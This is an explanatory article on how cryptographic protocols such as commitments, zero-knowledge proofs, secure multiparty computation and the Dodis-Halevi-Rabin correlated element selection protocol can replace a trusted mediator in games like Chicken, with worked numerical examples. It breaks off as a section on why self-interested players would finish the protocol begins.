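# Replacing a trusted mediator with cryptography while keeping information private

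## What does a trusted mediator do, and which cryptographic tools could do it instead?

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted party that helps players whose interests differ. It can collect private information from them, give each of them confidential advice, or vouch for a fact about one player that the others can't check. With a mediator, players can often reach outcomes that are better for all of them than any they could reach alone. But the mediator sees their secrets, and nothing in the arrangement stops it from leaking one or favouring a side. Cryptographic protocols, which are fixed procedures for exchanging messages, can do some of the mediator's work without a trusted party. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin noted that game theory and cryptography had seldom borrowed from each other, and used cryptography to remove the mediator from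 a two-player game.

### Chicken, with and without a mediator

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to dare (D) or chicken out (C). The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First player: D | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players would be fairly content with (C,C), but it is not stable, because a player who expects the other to play C gets 5 by daring and only 4 by giving way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies from which no single player gains by deviating, and Chicken has three of them. In (D,C), the first player dares and gets 5, while the second gives way and gets 1. In (C,D), the payoffs are reversed. In the third equilibrium, each player privately tosses a fair coin to choose. Against such an opponent, C earns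 half of 4 plus half of 1, and D earns half of 5 plus half of 0. Both actions average 5/2, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. The average is lowered by the one time in four that both players dare and get 0.

The players could also toss one coin that both can see to decide who dares. Each then gets 3 on average, the highest equal payoff that any mixture of the three Nash equilibria can give.

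A mediator can do better. It picks (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C), each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only that player's own action. If both obey, each gets an average of (4 + 1 + 5)/3, or 3 1/3. Neither player gains by disobeying if the other obeys. A player told to play D knows the other was told to play C, because the mediator never picks (D,D), so obeying yields 5, the highest payoff in the game. For a player told to play C, the other is equally likely to have been told C or D. Playing C then yields an average of (4 + 1)/2, or 5/2, and switching to D yields (5 + 0)/2, also 5/2.

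This is a correlated equilibrium: a joint distribution over actions such that each player, knowing only its own recommended action, does best to follow it. In symbols, let p be the distribution and u the player's payoff. For every action a that the mediator might recommend and every alternative b,

$$\sum_{s} p(a,s)\,u(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} p(a,s)\,u(b,s),$$

where s runs over what the other players might do. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so does every mixture of Nash equilibria, but so do some distributions that no such mixture can produce.

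The inequality also explains the tie in the incentive check. Write q for the probability of (C,C) and r for that of (C,D). On receiving C, the first player compares 4q + r from obeying with 5q from daring, and obeys only if r is at least q. By the same reasoning for the second player, (D,C) must also have probability at least q. The three probabilities sum to at most 1, so q cannot exceed 1/3, which is the probability the mediator already gives (C,C). Other payoffs can make obeying strictly better. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used a version of Chicken that gives each player 6 for (C,C) and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. The same three-way draw then gives each player an expected payoff of 5, and a player who receives C expects 4 from obeying and 3 1/2 from daring.

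A mediator can leave the players worse off. Dodis and Rabin point out in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that a draw over (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D) is also a correlated equilibrium of the original Chicken, and it gives the players less than any arrangement with equal payoffs that they could reach without a mediator.

| Arrangement | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) | Average for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
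| Independent coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 1/2 |
| One public coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| Helpful mediator | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 1/3 |
| Harmful mediator | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

People follow such advice fairly often. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews the laboratory work, including a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich. Subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. The second figure is close to what ignoring the recommendations would give. The reason subjects didn't follow a quarter of the equilibrium recommendations is less clear, but Forges and Ray note that they may not have worked out the conditional probabilities or may have doubted that their partner was rational.

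### Why the recommendations must stay private

Suppose the mediator reads its recommendations aloud. When it announces (C,C), each player knows that the other means to play C, and switches to D to get 5 instead of 4. Since both switch, both get 0. Players will therefore follow public recommendations only if they form a Nash equilibrium, which leaves them with the public coin and its average of 3. Keeping the recommendations private raises each player's average in this game by a third of a point.

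A leak to only one player does a different kind of damage. Suppose the first player sees both recommendations while the second sees only its own. The first player now dares when the draw is (C,C) and otherwise follows its recommendation. Its average payoff rises from 3 1/3 to 3 2/3, and the second player's falls to 2 1/3. The second player cannot gain by disobeying, because the first player now dares whenever the second is told C, so playing C gives the second player 1 and playing D would give it 0. Any protocol that replaces the mediator therefore has to protect each player from the other as well as from outsiders.

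A player's own recommendation can reveal something about the other player's. A player who receives D, for example, learns the other's advice exactly. Privacy therefore requires that nobody learn more than their own recommendation implies.

### Binding and confirming

Besides drawing private advice, a mediator can hold a secret rule that someone is bound to follow. For example, a seller may deposit a reserve price with a notary before an auction, so that the bidders do not see the figure and the seller cannot raise it after seeing the bids. A mediator may also confirm a fact, as when an accountant tells a seller that a buyer has enough money without handing over the bank statements.

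A mediator that can bind players to its choices can achieve outcomes that a mediator that only advises them cannot. Forges and Ray illustrate this with a game by Moulin and Vial in which each player has three actions.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The game's only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. A mediator who drew one of the three diagonal outcomes at random would give each player an average of 4, but the players would not obey it. If the first player is told to play Bottom, it knows that the second has been told to play Right, so it switches to Top and gets 4 instead of 2. The outcome changes if each player can choose, before the draw, to hand over its move to the mediator irrevocably. If the second player does so, the first expects 4 from doing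 the same and at most 8/3 from choosing its own action, so both hand over their moves. Game theorists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. It depends on strategic commitment, which means being bound to a future course of action.

Players often have private information too. A player's type is whatever it alone knows that affects the payoffs, such as its costs, its strength or how much it wants the item on sale. In a communication equilibrium, each player reports its type to a mediator, which then draws a recommended action for each player from a distribution that depends on all the reports. The equilibrium condition is that no player gains by misreporting its type, disobeying its recommendation, or doing both. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) contrasts this with correlated equilibrium, where the players tell the mediator nothing and it only sends messages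 to them. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm describe the more capable mediator as one that can receive, send and remember messages. A replacement has to do all three without keeping the memory in any one place.

### Commitment schemes

A commitment scheme works like a digital sealed envelope. The sender puts a value in, hands the envelope over, and opens it later. The scheme is hiding if the receiver can learn nothing about the value before the sender opens the envelope, and binding if the sender cannot open it to show a different value.

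Most such schemes rest on a one-way function, which a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly invert except on a negligible fraction of values. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) gives a small example. Alice and Bob have divorced, live in different cities, and want to decide who gets the car by tossing a coin over the telephone. Neither trusts the other to toss it. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way function that never gives two numbers the same value. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob computes f(x) to check that it matches the value she sent earlier.

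A function can be hard to invert and still reveal whether x is even, so ordinary one-wayness is not quite enough for this. Blum's actual protocol uses squares. Bob picks two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. He keeps the primes secret and sends Alice their product, n. Alice picks x and sends back the remainder when x² is divided by n.

An example with n = 21 shows the mechanism, though 21 is far too small to be secure. Alice picks 2 and sends its square, 4. Four numbers below 21 have squares that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21: 2, 5, 16 and 19. Each has a label called the Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute quickly. The label is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob can find all four numbers because he knows that 21 is 3 times 7, but he cannot tell which one Alice picked. His guess at its label serves as the coin toss. Alice cannot change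 the label after hearing his guess, because she would need a number from the other pair. Having both 2 and 5, for example, would let her factor n, since the common factor of 5 − 2 and 21 is 3. Blum assumed that a thousand of the best computers of 1980 could not factor a 160-digit n, the size he proposed, within five years. Mathematicians have since factored numbers of that length, and current schemes use much longer ones.

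The hiding in this version is absolute, since no amount of computing would tell Bob which number Alice chose, but the binding depends on factoring being hard. In the first version, the binding is absolute because only one x fits f(x), and the hiding depends on f. A designer can choose which guarantee depends on an assumption.

In the textbook *Cryptography*, the sender seals a single bit b by drawing a random x, computing y = f(b, x) and handing over y. The sender unseals the bit by revealing b and x. Without the random x, the receiver could seal a 0 and a 1 and see which result matched y.

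Binding in this sense is narrower than strategic commitment. It stops Alice from changing what is in the envelope, but does not oblige her to open it or act on the contents. If she dislikes Bob's guess, she can hang up. Blum therefore had the parties sign their messages so that a judge could force the loser to finish, which means they still need a trusted party when something goes wrong.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

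Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, credits Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with defining zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is an exchange between a prover and a verifier that satisfies three conditions. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false statement has only a tiny chance of convincing the verifier. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This condition holds if the verifier could have produced everything it saw by itself.

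The coin toss already contains an example, although Blum's earlier paper does not use the term. If Bob built n wrongly, the numbers with a given square might all have the same label, and Bob could then compute the right guess. Alice therefore wants proof that numbers with the same square have both labels, but Bob does not want to reveal his primes. Bob sends her a square, say 4. Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for a number with that square and the label +1 or one with the label −1. Bob answers 5 if she asks for +1 and 2 if she asks for −1.

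If n is sound, Bob can always answer. If it is not, every number with that square has the same label, so Alice, who chooses her question by coin flip, catches him half the time. After 80 rounds, a cheating Bob goes undetected with probability 1/2⁸⁰. In each round, Alice sees only a square and one number that produces it, a pair she could have made herself by squaring a number she chose. She never sees both answers for the same square, which together would let her factor n. Blum's protocol asks all 80 questions at once. If Alice asks them one at a time instead, the protocol meets all three conditions.

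The proof covers only one statement, that n has the property the coin toss needs. Blum notes that it does not establish that n is a product of just two primes. A related kind of proof concerns what the prover knows. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) describes protocols in which a prover shows that it has a checkable secret, and the verifier learns nothing about the secret itself. Neither kind of proof can establish a fact about the outside world unless something ties that fact to the data in the proof. For example, a zero-knowledge proof about a bank balance does not show that the record the balance came from is accurate.

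### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs while learning only their own outputs. The simplest case is addition. In an example from the slides for Boston University's *MPC in the Real World* (2016), three parties hold the numbers 80, 30 and 50 and want to learn only the total.

All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,160 counts as 160. Each party splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two parties. The shares might be as follows.

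| | Held by party 1 | Held by party 2 | Held by party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of party 1's 80 | 417 | 902 | 761 |
| Shares of party 2's 30 | 655 | 128 | 247 |
| Shares of party 3's 50 | 340 | 596 | 114 |
| Subtotal | 412 | 626 | 122 |

Each party adds up its own column and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 1,160, which wraps round to 160, the correct sum. No party has seen another's number. Party 1 holds only one share of party 2's 30. That share, 655, fits any number equally well, because the other two shares could be anything. The University of Toronto's *CSC310 Tutorial 12* works through the same scheme with single bits instead of numbers.

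The parties also have to multiply if they want to compute more than sums. Dodis and Rabin describe the classical method, Shamir secret sharing, in which a dealer hides a number as a random polynomial's value at zero. If the polynomial is a straight line and arithmetic wraps round at 11, a dealer with the secret 5 might choose 5 + 3x and give three parties its values at 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 8, 0 and 3. Any two parties can draw the line through their points and read off 5. One party alone can draw a line from its point to every possible secret, so its share doesn't reveal which is correct. Polynomials of higher degree raise the number of parties that must cooperate. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares without sending any messages. Multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, but any function a computer can evaluate breaks down into additions and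 multiplications, so they can compute it step by step and reveal only the result.

A common building block for two parties is oblivious transfer. The sender offers several messages, and the receiver chooses one to receive. The sender does not learn which message the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the others.

The sum protocol assumes that the parties are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the instructions but may study whatever they receive. If a party announced a false subtotal, the total would be wrong and nobody would notice. The usual fix uses the two earlier tools. Parties commit to their data at the start, and after each message the sender proves in zero knowledge that it computed the message as the protocol requires.

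A mediator who draws private advice is also evaluating a function. The function can be random, provided that no party controls the randomness, and it can give each party a different output. In Chicken, it takes no inputs and gives each player a recommendation. The next section shows how two players can evaluate it between themselves.

### The comparison with an ideal trusted party

Cryptographers define security by comparing two worlds, because a list of everything that must not go wrong might miss something. In the ideal world, the parties give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the function and gives each party its output. In the real world, they have only the protocol. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* describes the common aim as a guarantee that the protocol is "just as good" as the ideal process.

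Dodis and Rabin require that for any adversary controlling some of the parties in the real protocol, there is another adversary, the simulator, that controls the same parties in the ideal world and produces the same results. On any inputs, the honest parties' outputs together with whatever the adversary ends up knowing must look alike in both worlds. "Alike" can mean identical, but more often it means that no efficient program can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as keys grow longer.

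The sum protocol passes the test for a single curious party. Party 1 sees two incoming shares, 655 and 340, and two announcements, 626 and 122. A simulator given only party 1's own data and the total can generate messages like these. It draws two random shares, adds up party 1's column to get that party's announcement, draws another announcement at random, and sets the last one so that all three add up to the total, 160. The simulated messages have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, so party 1 learns nothing from the real ones beyond the total.

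The definition also doesn't require a protocol to prevent anything that would be possible with a trusted party. Party 1 can still subtract its own 80 from the total and conclude that the others hold 80 between them. Parties 1 and 2 can pool their numbers and deduce the third, and anyone can enter a false number. Versions of the definition differ in what they guarantee about delivery. The strongest guarantees every honest party its output. A weaker one, fairness, guarantees that if anyone gets an output, all the honest parties do. The weakest still guarantees correctness and privacy, but a cheater can get its own output and keep the others from getting theirs.

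### Honest, malicious or self-interested

A player in Chicken who receives its advice first and then breaks off the protocol is such a cheater, and cryptography and game theory model the parties differently. Cryptography divides them into honest parties, who follow instructions for no stated reason, and malicious ones, who may do anything, even harm themselves. Game theory instead assumes that every player follows or abandons the protocol depending on which gives it the higher payoff.

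Dodis and Rabin set out several other differences between the fields. Privacy is the purpose of a cryptographic protocol, while in Chicken it is a means of getting the players to obey. Cryptographers usually assume the adversary is limited to feasible computation. Much of game theory sets no such limit, but a player with unlimited computing power could factor Alice and Bob's n. Cryptographers also try to withstand large coalitions, while the standard equilibrium concepts consider one deviator at a time. Finally, the cryptographic model does not include punishment. A protocol may expose and exclude a cheat, but only so that the remaining parties can finish the computation. In a game, a player caught cheating can't be excluded. Both players must still choose between C and D after the conversation breaks down, and the cheat will choose whichever suits it best.

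## How can two players draw secret, correlated recommendations by themselves?

Two players can replace the public coin by talking. Each picks 0 or 1 at random, and both announce their numbers at the same moment. If the sum is even, the first player dares and the second gives way. If it is odd, they swap roles. As long as one player picks at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the result. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) works through this jointly controlled lottery for a game of Chicken. With the payoffs from the previous section, the lottery gives each player 3 on average. The mediator's private advice gave each player 3 1/3, and more talk of this kind cannot close the gap.

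### Why talking is not enough

Game theorists call such conversation cheap talk, because the messages cost nothing and bind nobody. Dodis and colleagues credit Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, with showing that two players with unlimited computing power who only talk cannot get beyond mixtures of Nash equilibria. (With four or more players, talk is enough.)

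As Vida and Forges (2011) explain in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, a two-person conversation cannot imitate private advice because both players know every message. Each player starts with its own coin tosses, which are independent of the other's, and every message depends only on the sender's tosses and the earlier messages. A message may reveal something about those tosses, but it reveals it to both players. Given the shared record of messages, what one player still keeps secret is therefore independent of what the other keeps secret, and so are their final actions. In equilibrium, each action must also be a best reply to what the record implies about the other player. Independent actions that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium, so every conversation ends in one, and the average over all possible conversations is a mixture of Nash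 equilibria.

Therefore, no conversation in Chicken can end with both players sure to choose C. The extra third of a point comes from the mediator recommending C to both players a third of the time.

Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013), in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, worked out which joint distributions two players can safely draw from without any computational assumption, even if one of them is malicious. Their condition can be described using a graph with a dot for each recommendation each player might get, and a line between two dots if those recommendations can occur together. The lines group the dots into connected clusters. If the players can speak simultaneously, they can safely draw from the distribution only if the two recommendations are independent within each cluster. In that case, they pick a cluster by public lottery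 and then choose their actions separately.

The public coin passes because each of its two clusters has a single line. The mediator's draw in Chicken fails. Its three lines, for (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C), connect all four dots into one cluster, and the recommendations within that cluster are not independent, since one player's D always comes with the other's C.

If the players have to take turns, even the coin toss fails, because whoever speaks second can choose the number that suits them. Wang and colleagues show that only independent draws are then safe. Blum's sealed envelope fixes the coin toss, but it requires an assumption about what the players can compute.

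### Messages that the other player cannot read

Several authors have avoided the limit by changing what the players can do. Vida and Forges mention a method by Ben-Porath in which the players also pass each other urns or envelopes. In Vida and Forges's own method, the players see correlated private signals before they start to talk.

Blume's method needs no equipment. In his version of Chicken, a player who gives way to a daring opponent gets 2 instead of 1, so the lottery is worth 3 1/2 to each player. Pam, a physician, and Leo, a lawyer, run the lottery in their own professional jargon. Each understands the other's jargon with probability 2/3, and neither knows whether the other has understood. A player who understands follows the lottery's result, and a player who doesn't plays C. For example, if the lottery selects Pam to dare, she does so with probability 2/3, and otherwise both play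 C. Overall, (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) each occur a third of the time, and each player averages 3 2/3.

A player who has not understood the other's jargon expects the other to play C with probability 2/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 10/3, so the player has no reason to dare. A player who understands averages 3 5/6, half a point more. Each player so has a reason to learn the other's jargon, but Blume's model rules out such learning.

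Encryption can create the same kind of ignorance whenever it is needed. A player can hold an encrypted message without being able to read it if decrypting it would take more computing power than the player has.

### The theorem

Dodis and colleagues add a conversation to the original game. The two players first exchange messages, and then choose their actions simultaneously and receive the usual payoffs. A strategy in this extended game is an efficient program that fixes what to send and how to act in every situation. A pair of such strategies, σ₁ and σ₂, is a computational Nash equilibrium if no efficient alternative gains more than a negligible amount. For the first player, this means that every efficient σ₁′ satisfies

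$$u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)\;\le\;u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)+\mathrm{negl}(k),$$

where k is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and negl(k) is an amount negligible in k. The same must hold for the second player.

They prove that if secure two-party computation is possible, then for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game there is a computational Nash equilibrium of the extended game with the same payoffs. In Chicken, the players can therefore each get 3 1/3 without a mediator.

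This is consistent with Bárány's limit, which applies to players who can work out everything that the record of their conversation implies. A player with unlimited computing power could decrypt an encrypted recommendation in that record, but a player with ordinary computing power cannot, so the advice stays private.

Urbano and Vila published a similar result in 2002, and later papers still cite it alongside this one. But Teague showed in 2008 that Urbano and Vila's approach was flawed, as *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen) notes.

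### Drawing a pair from a list

General-purpose secure computation would be enough to prove the theorem, but Dodis and colleagues also designed a faster protocol for the case that most common games need, in which the mediator picks one pair of actions at random from a short list. They call this task Correlated Element Selection. Both players know the list, and each must learn only its own half of the chosen pair. One player acts as the Preparer and the other as the Chooser.

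The protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Each encryption uses fresh randomness, so two encryptions of C look unrelated. Anyone must also be able to re-randomise an encrypted message, turning it into a new encryption of the same content without learning the content. Dodis and colleagues call this blinding.

One suitable encryption scheme is by Goldwasser and Micali, and the number 21 from Blum's coin toss can illustrate it. A player encrypts C by picking a random r that shares no factor with 21 and taking the remainder when r² is divided by 21, which gives 1, 4 or 16. Encrypting D works the same way with −r² and gives 5, 17 or 20. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 times 7 can decrypt by dividing by 3, since encryptions of C leave a remainder of 1 and encryptions of D leave 2. With larger primes the test is a little longer.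 If a large n replaces 21, nobody knows an efficient way to tell encryptions of C from encryptions of D without the factors of n. Multiplying an encrypted number by another random square re-randomises it.

Let the first player in Chicken be the Preparer, who holds the secret key. The list is (C,C), (C,D), (D,C), with the Preparer's action first in each pair.

1. The Preparer shuffles the list and encrypts every entry separately. Suppose the new order is (D,C), (C,C), (C,D). It might send the rows (17, 16), (4, 1) and (16, 5).
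2. The Chooser picks a row at random, say the second. It re-randomises the first entry, 4, by multiplying it by the square 16. That makes 64, which leaves a remainder of 1, so it sends back 1.
3. The Preparer decrypts 1 and gets C, which is its recommendation. It then opens the whole second column by sending each action together with the r that it used, namely C with 4, C with 8 and D with 11.
4. The Chooser checks its own row. The square of 8 is 64, which leaves 1, the number it received in step 1. Its recommendation is therefore C.

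| After step | What the Preparer knows | What the Chooser knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order of the rows | Three rows that it cannot read |
| 2 | One re-randomised number from an unknown row | That it picked row 2 |
| 3 | Its own action is C, and the other's is C or D | The second column reads C, C, D |
| 4 | The same | Its own action is C, and the other's is C or D |

The Preparer cannot tell whether the Chooser picked the second row or the third. The number 1 is equally likely to have come from 4 or from 16, so even unlimited computing power would not help. The Chooser already knew that the second column contained two Cs and a D, so seeing that column revealed only their positions. The first column stays encrypted, so the Chooser cannot tell which of the two Cs goes with the Preparer's D, provided its computing power is limited. Some commitment schemes also protect one player's secret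 absolutely and the other's only under an assumption.

The draw is fair as long as at least one player randomises. The Preparer's shuffle makes the result random even if the Chooser always picks the top row, and a random pick by the Chooser makes it random even if the Preparer never shuffles.

In a simpler version for players who follow the instructions, the Chooser also sends the second entry of its row, disguised by adding a random number to the hidden action. The Preparer decrypts it and returns the result, and the Chooser subtracts the random number to recover the action. If players might not follow the instructions, the Preparer would have to prove that it had decrypted correctly. Opening the whole column makes that proof unnecessary.

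### What the proofs prevent

Without further safeguards, both players could cheat. Suppose the Preparer encrypts a false list with the rows (D,C), (D,C) and (C,D). The second column still contains two Cs and a D, so the Chooser notices nothing when it opens its recommendation. But the Preparer now gets D two times in three, always when the Chooser gets C, and its average payoff rises from 3 1/3 to 3 2/3. To prevent this, the Preparer has to prove in zero knowledge after step 1 that it knows a shuffle and a set of random numbers that turn the agreed list into the encrypted rows it sent.

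A proof of this kind can work much like the questions in Blum's coin toss. The Preparer makes a second shuffled and re-randomised copy of the rows. The Chooser tosses a coin and asks the Preparer either to open the copy, which shows that it contains the agreed list, or to show how the copy was made from the original rows. A Preparer with a false list can meet at most one of these requests, so the Chooser catches the Preparer in each round with probability at least 1/2. Either response alone reveals nothing about the original order.

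The Chooser has a simpler way to cheat. Because anyone can encrypt, it could ignore the rows in step 2 and send a fresh encryption of C. The Preparer would then play C every time, and the Chooser would dare and collect 5. To prevent this, the Chooser proves that it made its message by re-randomising the first entry of one of the rows. The proof must not reveal which row, but Dodis and colleagues found that it need not be fully zero-knowledge, as long as it looks the same whichever eligible row the Chooser picked.

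In step 3, the Preparer can't convince the Chooser that a D is a C, because it would need a number whose square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21, and there isn't one. The encryption therefore also prevents the Preparer from changing an entry after encrypting it. This depends on a properly built key. If n = 65, for example, 8² leaves the same remainder as −1, so every encryption of C is also an encryption of D, and the Preparer could reveal an entry as either one. The Preparer therefore has to prove at the start that its key is sound.

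Dodis and colleagues suggest that some of these proofs might be unnecessary in games where a player has no reason to cheat. In Chicken, the false list and the false choice each benefit the player who makes it, so both proofs are needed.

The whole protocol takes five messages, because the players can run the proofs alongside the main steps. Most of the computing goes into blinding. For a list of n pairs, the shuffle proof needs nk blinding operations and the choice proof needs about nk/2, for a total of about 3nk/2. With Chicken's three pairs and k = 80, that is about 360 operations, each of which takes only a couple of multiplications in the Goldwasser-Micali scheme.

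The list can become long if the pairs aren't equally likely. A pair with twice the probability of another appears twice as often, and a distribution that gives one pair a probability of 1/1,000 needs at least a thousand entries. *Efficient Correlated Action Selection* (Atallah, Blanton, Frikken and colleagues, 2006) describes the protocol as potentially quite inefficient for such distributions and builds on an extension by Teague to improve it.

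### Why cheating does not pay

The proofs expose a cheat but cannot force that player to choose C. The strategies must therefore also specify what a player does if it catches the other cheating or if the other stops early. Dodis and colleagues use minmax punishment, in which the honest player chooses the action that makes the cheat's best achievable payoff as low as possible. In Chicken, the honest player dares, so the cheat gets 1 for giving way or 0 for daring, and its minmax payoff is 1.

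The proof relies on the fact that, in a correlated equilibrium, obeying any recommendation gives a player an expected payoff at least as high as its minmax payoff. A recommendation gives the player some information about how the other will act, and obeying is a best reply given that information. The minmax payoff is what a best reply earns against the other player's most damaging behaviour, so a best reply to any other behaviour earns at least as much. In Chicken, the worst recommendation is C, which has an expected payoff of 5/2.

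With a trusted mediator, a cheating player sees its own recommendation first and can then stop the mediator from advising the other player. If it does, it gets its minmax payoff, which is never better than what it would get by obeying. If it doesn't, it is playing the original game with a mediator, where disobeying doesn't raise its payoff either.

The last step extends this to the real protocol. Security means that no efficient test can distinguish the protocol's results from those with a mediator. If some way of cheating earned noticeably more in the real protocol, the difference in payoffs would distinguish the two. A player can therefore gain only a negligible amount by cheating.

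The Preparer in Chicken, for example, learns its recommendation before the Chooser does. If it gets C and stops the protocol, the Chooser dares and the Preparer gets 1 instead of an expected 5/2. This reasoning assumes that the Chooser would carry out the punishment, but in some games the threat is not credible because punishing would also hurt the punisher.

### Which assumptions the players need

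In a model where the players take turns to speak, Hubáček and colleagues found that how much cryptography such results require depends on the payoffs the players want.

Reaching mixtures of Nash equilibria by talking requires one-way functions. The proof uses a game in which a player who dares while the other gives way gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both get 1 if they both give way and 0 if they both dare. Tossing a coin to decide who dares gives each an average of 2. If the players could reach these payoffs by talking, they could use the same conversation as a coin toss, with heads meaning that the first player dares and tails that the second does. A player who could noticeably bias the coin could earn noticeably more than 2, so the conversation would not be an equilibrium. The coin must therefore be fair, and Impagliazzo and Luby had already proved that such a coin toss is possible only if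 one-way functions exist.

One-way functions are also sufficient. Hubáček and colleagues credit this result to Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen's *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), but the result summarized in that paper is narrower. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen designed their protocol to avoid empty threats, and it covers only mixtures of Nash equilibria that no other such mixture beats for both players. This restriction doesn't matter for a plain computational Nash equilibrium, since the players can use Blum's coin-tossing protocol and minmax punishment.

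Going beyond mixtures can require oblivious transfer, the two-party building block described earlier. Hubáček and colleagues prove this for a version of Chicken that pays each player 15 if both give way and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 21 and the other gets 6. The mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, so each player averages 14. The proof shows that if both players average 14 by talking to each other instead, they must have recreated the mediator's draw exactly.

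Let β be the probability that both give way, and α the probability of each outcome in which only one player dares. When just one dares, the two players average 13 1/2, so an overall average of 14 requires α to be at most 1/3 and β to be at least 1/3. A player about to give way must not gain by daring instead, so 21β must be at most 15β + 6α, which means β is at most α. All three probabilities must therefore be 1/3. A player about to give way is then exactly indifferent between its two actions, so the conversation must not leak even a slight hint about the other's action, which would make daring profitable some of the time.

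After each draw, the players hold correlated secrets. A player told to dare knows what the other will do, while a player told to give way does not, and cannot tell whether the other knows. The players can use several such draws to construct oblivious transfer, which in turn lets them carry out any secure two-party computation. So if two players can play Chicken as well as they could with a mediator, they can also compute anything together in secret. Oblivious transfer is also sufficient for every correlated equilibrium in every two-player game, and Dodis and colleagues showed that blindable encryption provides oblivious transfer.

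Hubáček and colleagues conjectured that oblivious transfer is necessary for every correlated equilibrium payoff that no mixture of Nash equilibria can reach. They proved a version of this for an ideal device that reveals only the recommendations. A real conversation also leaves a record, and they could not show that the record always leaks little enough information. The proof for Chicken relies on the players being exactly indifferent about obeying. That argument doesn't apply to games where obeying is strictly better, as in Aumann's version, because a small leak might not change anyone's behaviour.

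### Probabilities that are not fractions

A list of n pairs can produce only rational probabilities, but some correlated equilibria have irrational ones, such as √2/4. Shitong Wang's *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) proposes a method for these that uses only cheap talk. It requires at least five players, so it does not change what two players can do. Three of the players split the distribution into parts with rational probabilities and encode the recommendations as meaningless labels. The other two learn a jointly drawn random number and pass on the labels that go with it.

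The argument has gaps. The players have to send each other exact real numbers, which generally don't fit in a finite message, and rounding them brings back fractions. Wang also claims without proof that following the method is a Nash equilibrium. Each player receives its recommendation several times, which guards against a single wrong message, but player 4 gets all its copies from player 5. Suppose players 1 and 4 want to choose the same side of a coin, and player 5 is paid only if they fail. Player 5 can send player 4 a consistent set of labels for a different random number. Player 5 can't read the labels, but it gains whenever they cause a mismatch. It would earn nothing by being honest, so no punishment can deter it.

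Two players with limited computing power can use general secure computation to approximate any probability with negligible error. They don't need a special method, because a computational Nash equilibrium already allows negligible gains from deviating.

### Who chooses the list?

Both players must hold the same list before the protocol starts, and the protocol doesn't help them agree on it. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) gives two protocols that also take the distribution as given. Both make the draw through a program on a blockchain, one using oblivious transfer and the other using short zero-knowledge proofs.

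In Chicken, the players have conflicting interests when they choose the list. The first player might propose a list of four pairs in which (D,C) appears twice and (C,C) and (C,D) once each. This is also a correlated equilibrium, and it gives the first player 3 3/4 on average and the second 2 3/4. The second player would prefer the mirror image. The first could even propose a list that contains only (D,C), a Nash equilibrium that gives it 5. The protocol would work equally well with any of these lists. The equal three-way draw may seem the natural compromise because the game is symmetric. In a game without that symmetry, the players would have to bargain over the list first.

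## Why would a self-interested player finish the protocol?

After two players agree on a list and start the protocol, nothing forces either of them to finish it. A mediator gives both players their advice at the same moment, so neither can interfere with the other's. A protocol delivers the advice through a series of messages, and Hubáček and colleagues point out two moves that this allows.

A player who learns its own recommendation first, as the Preparer does in the list protocol, can quit before the other learns anything.

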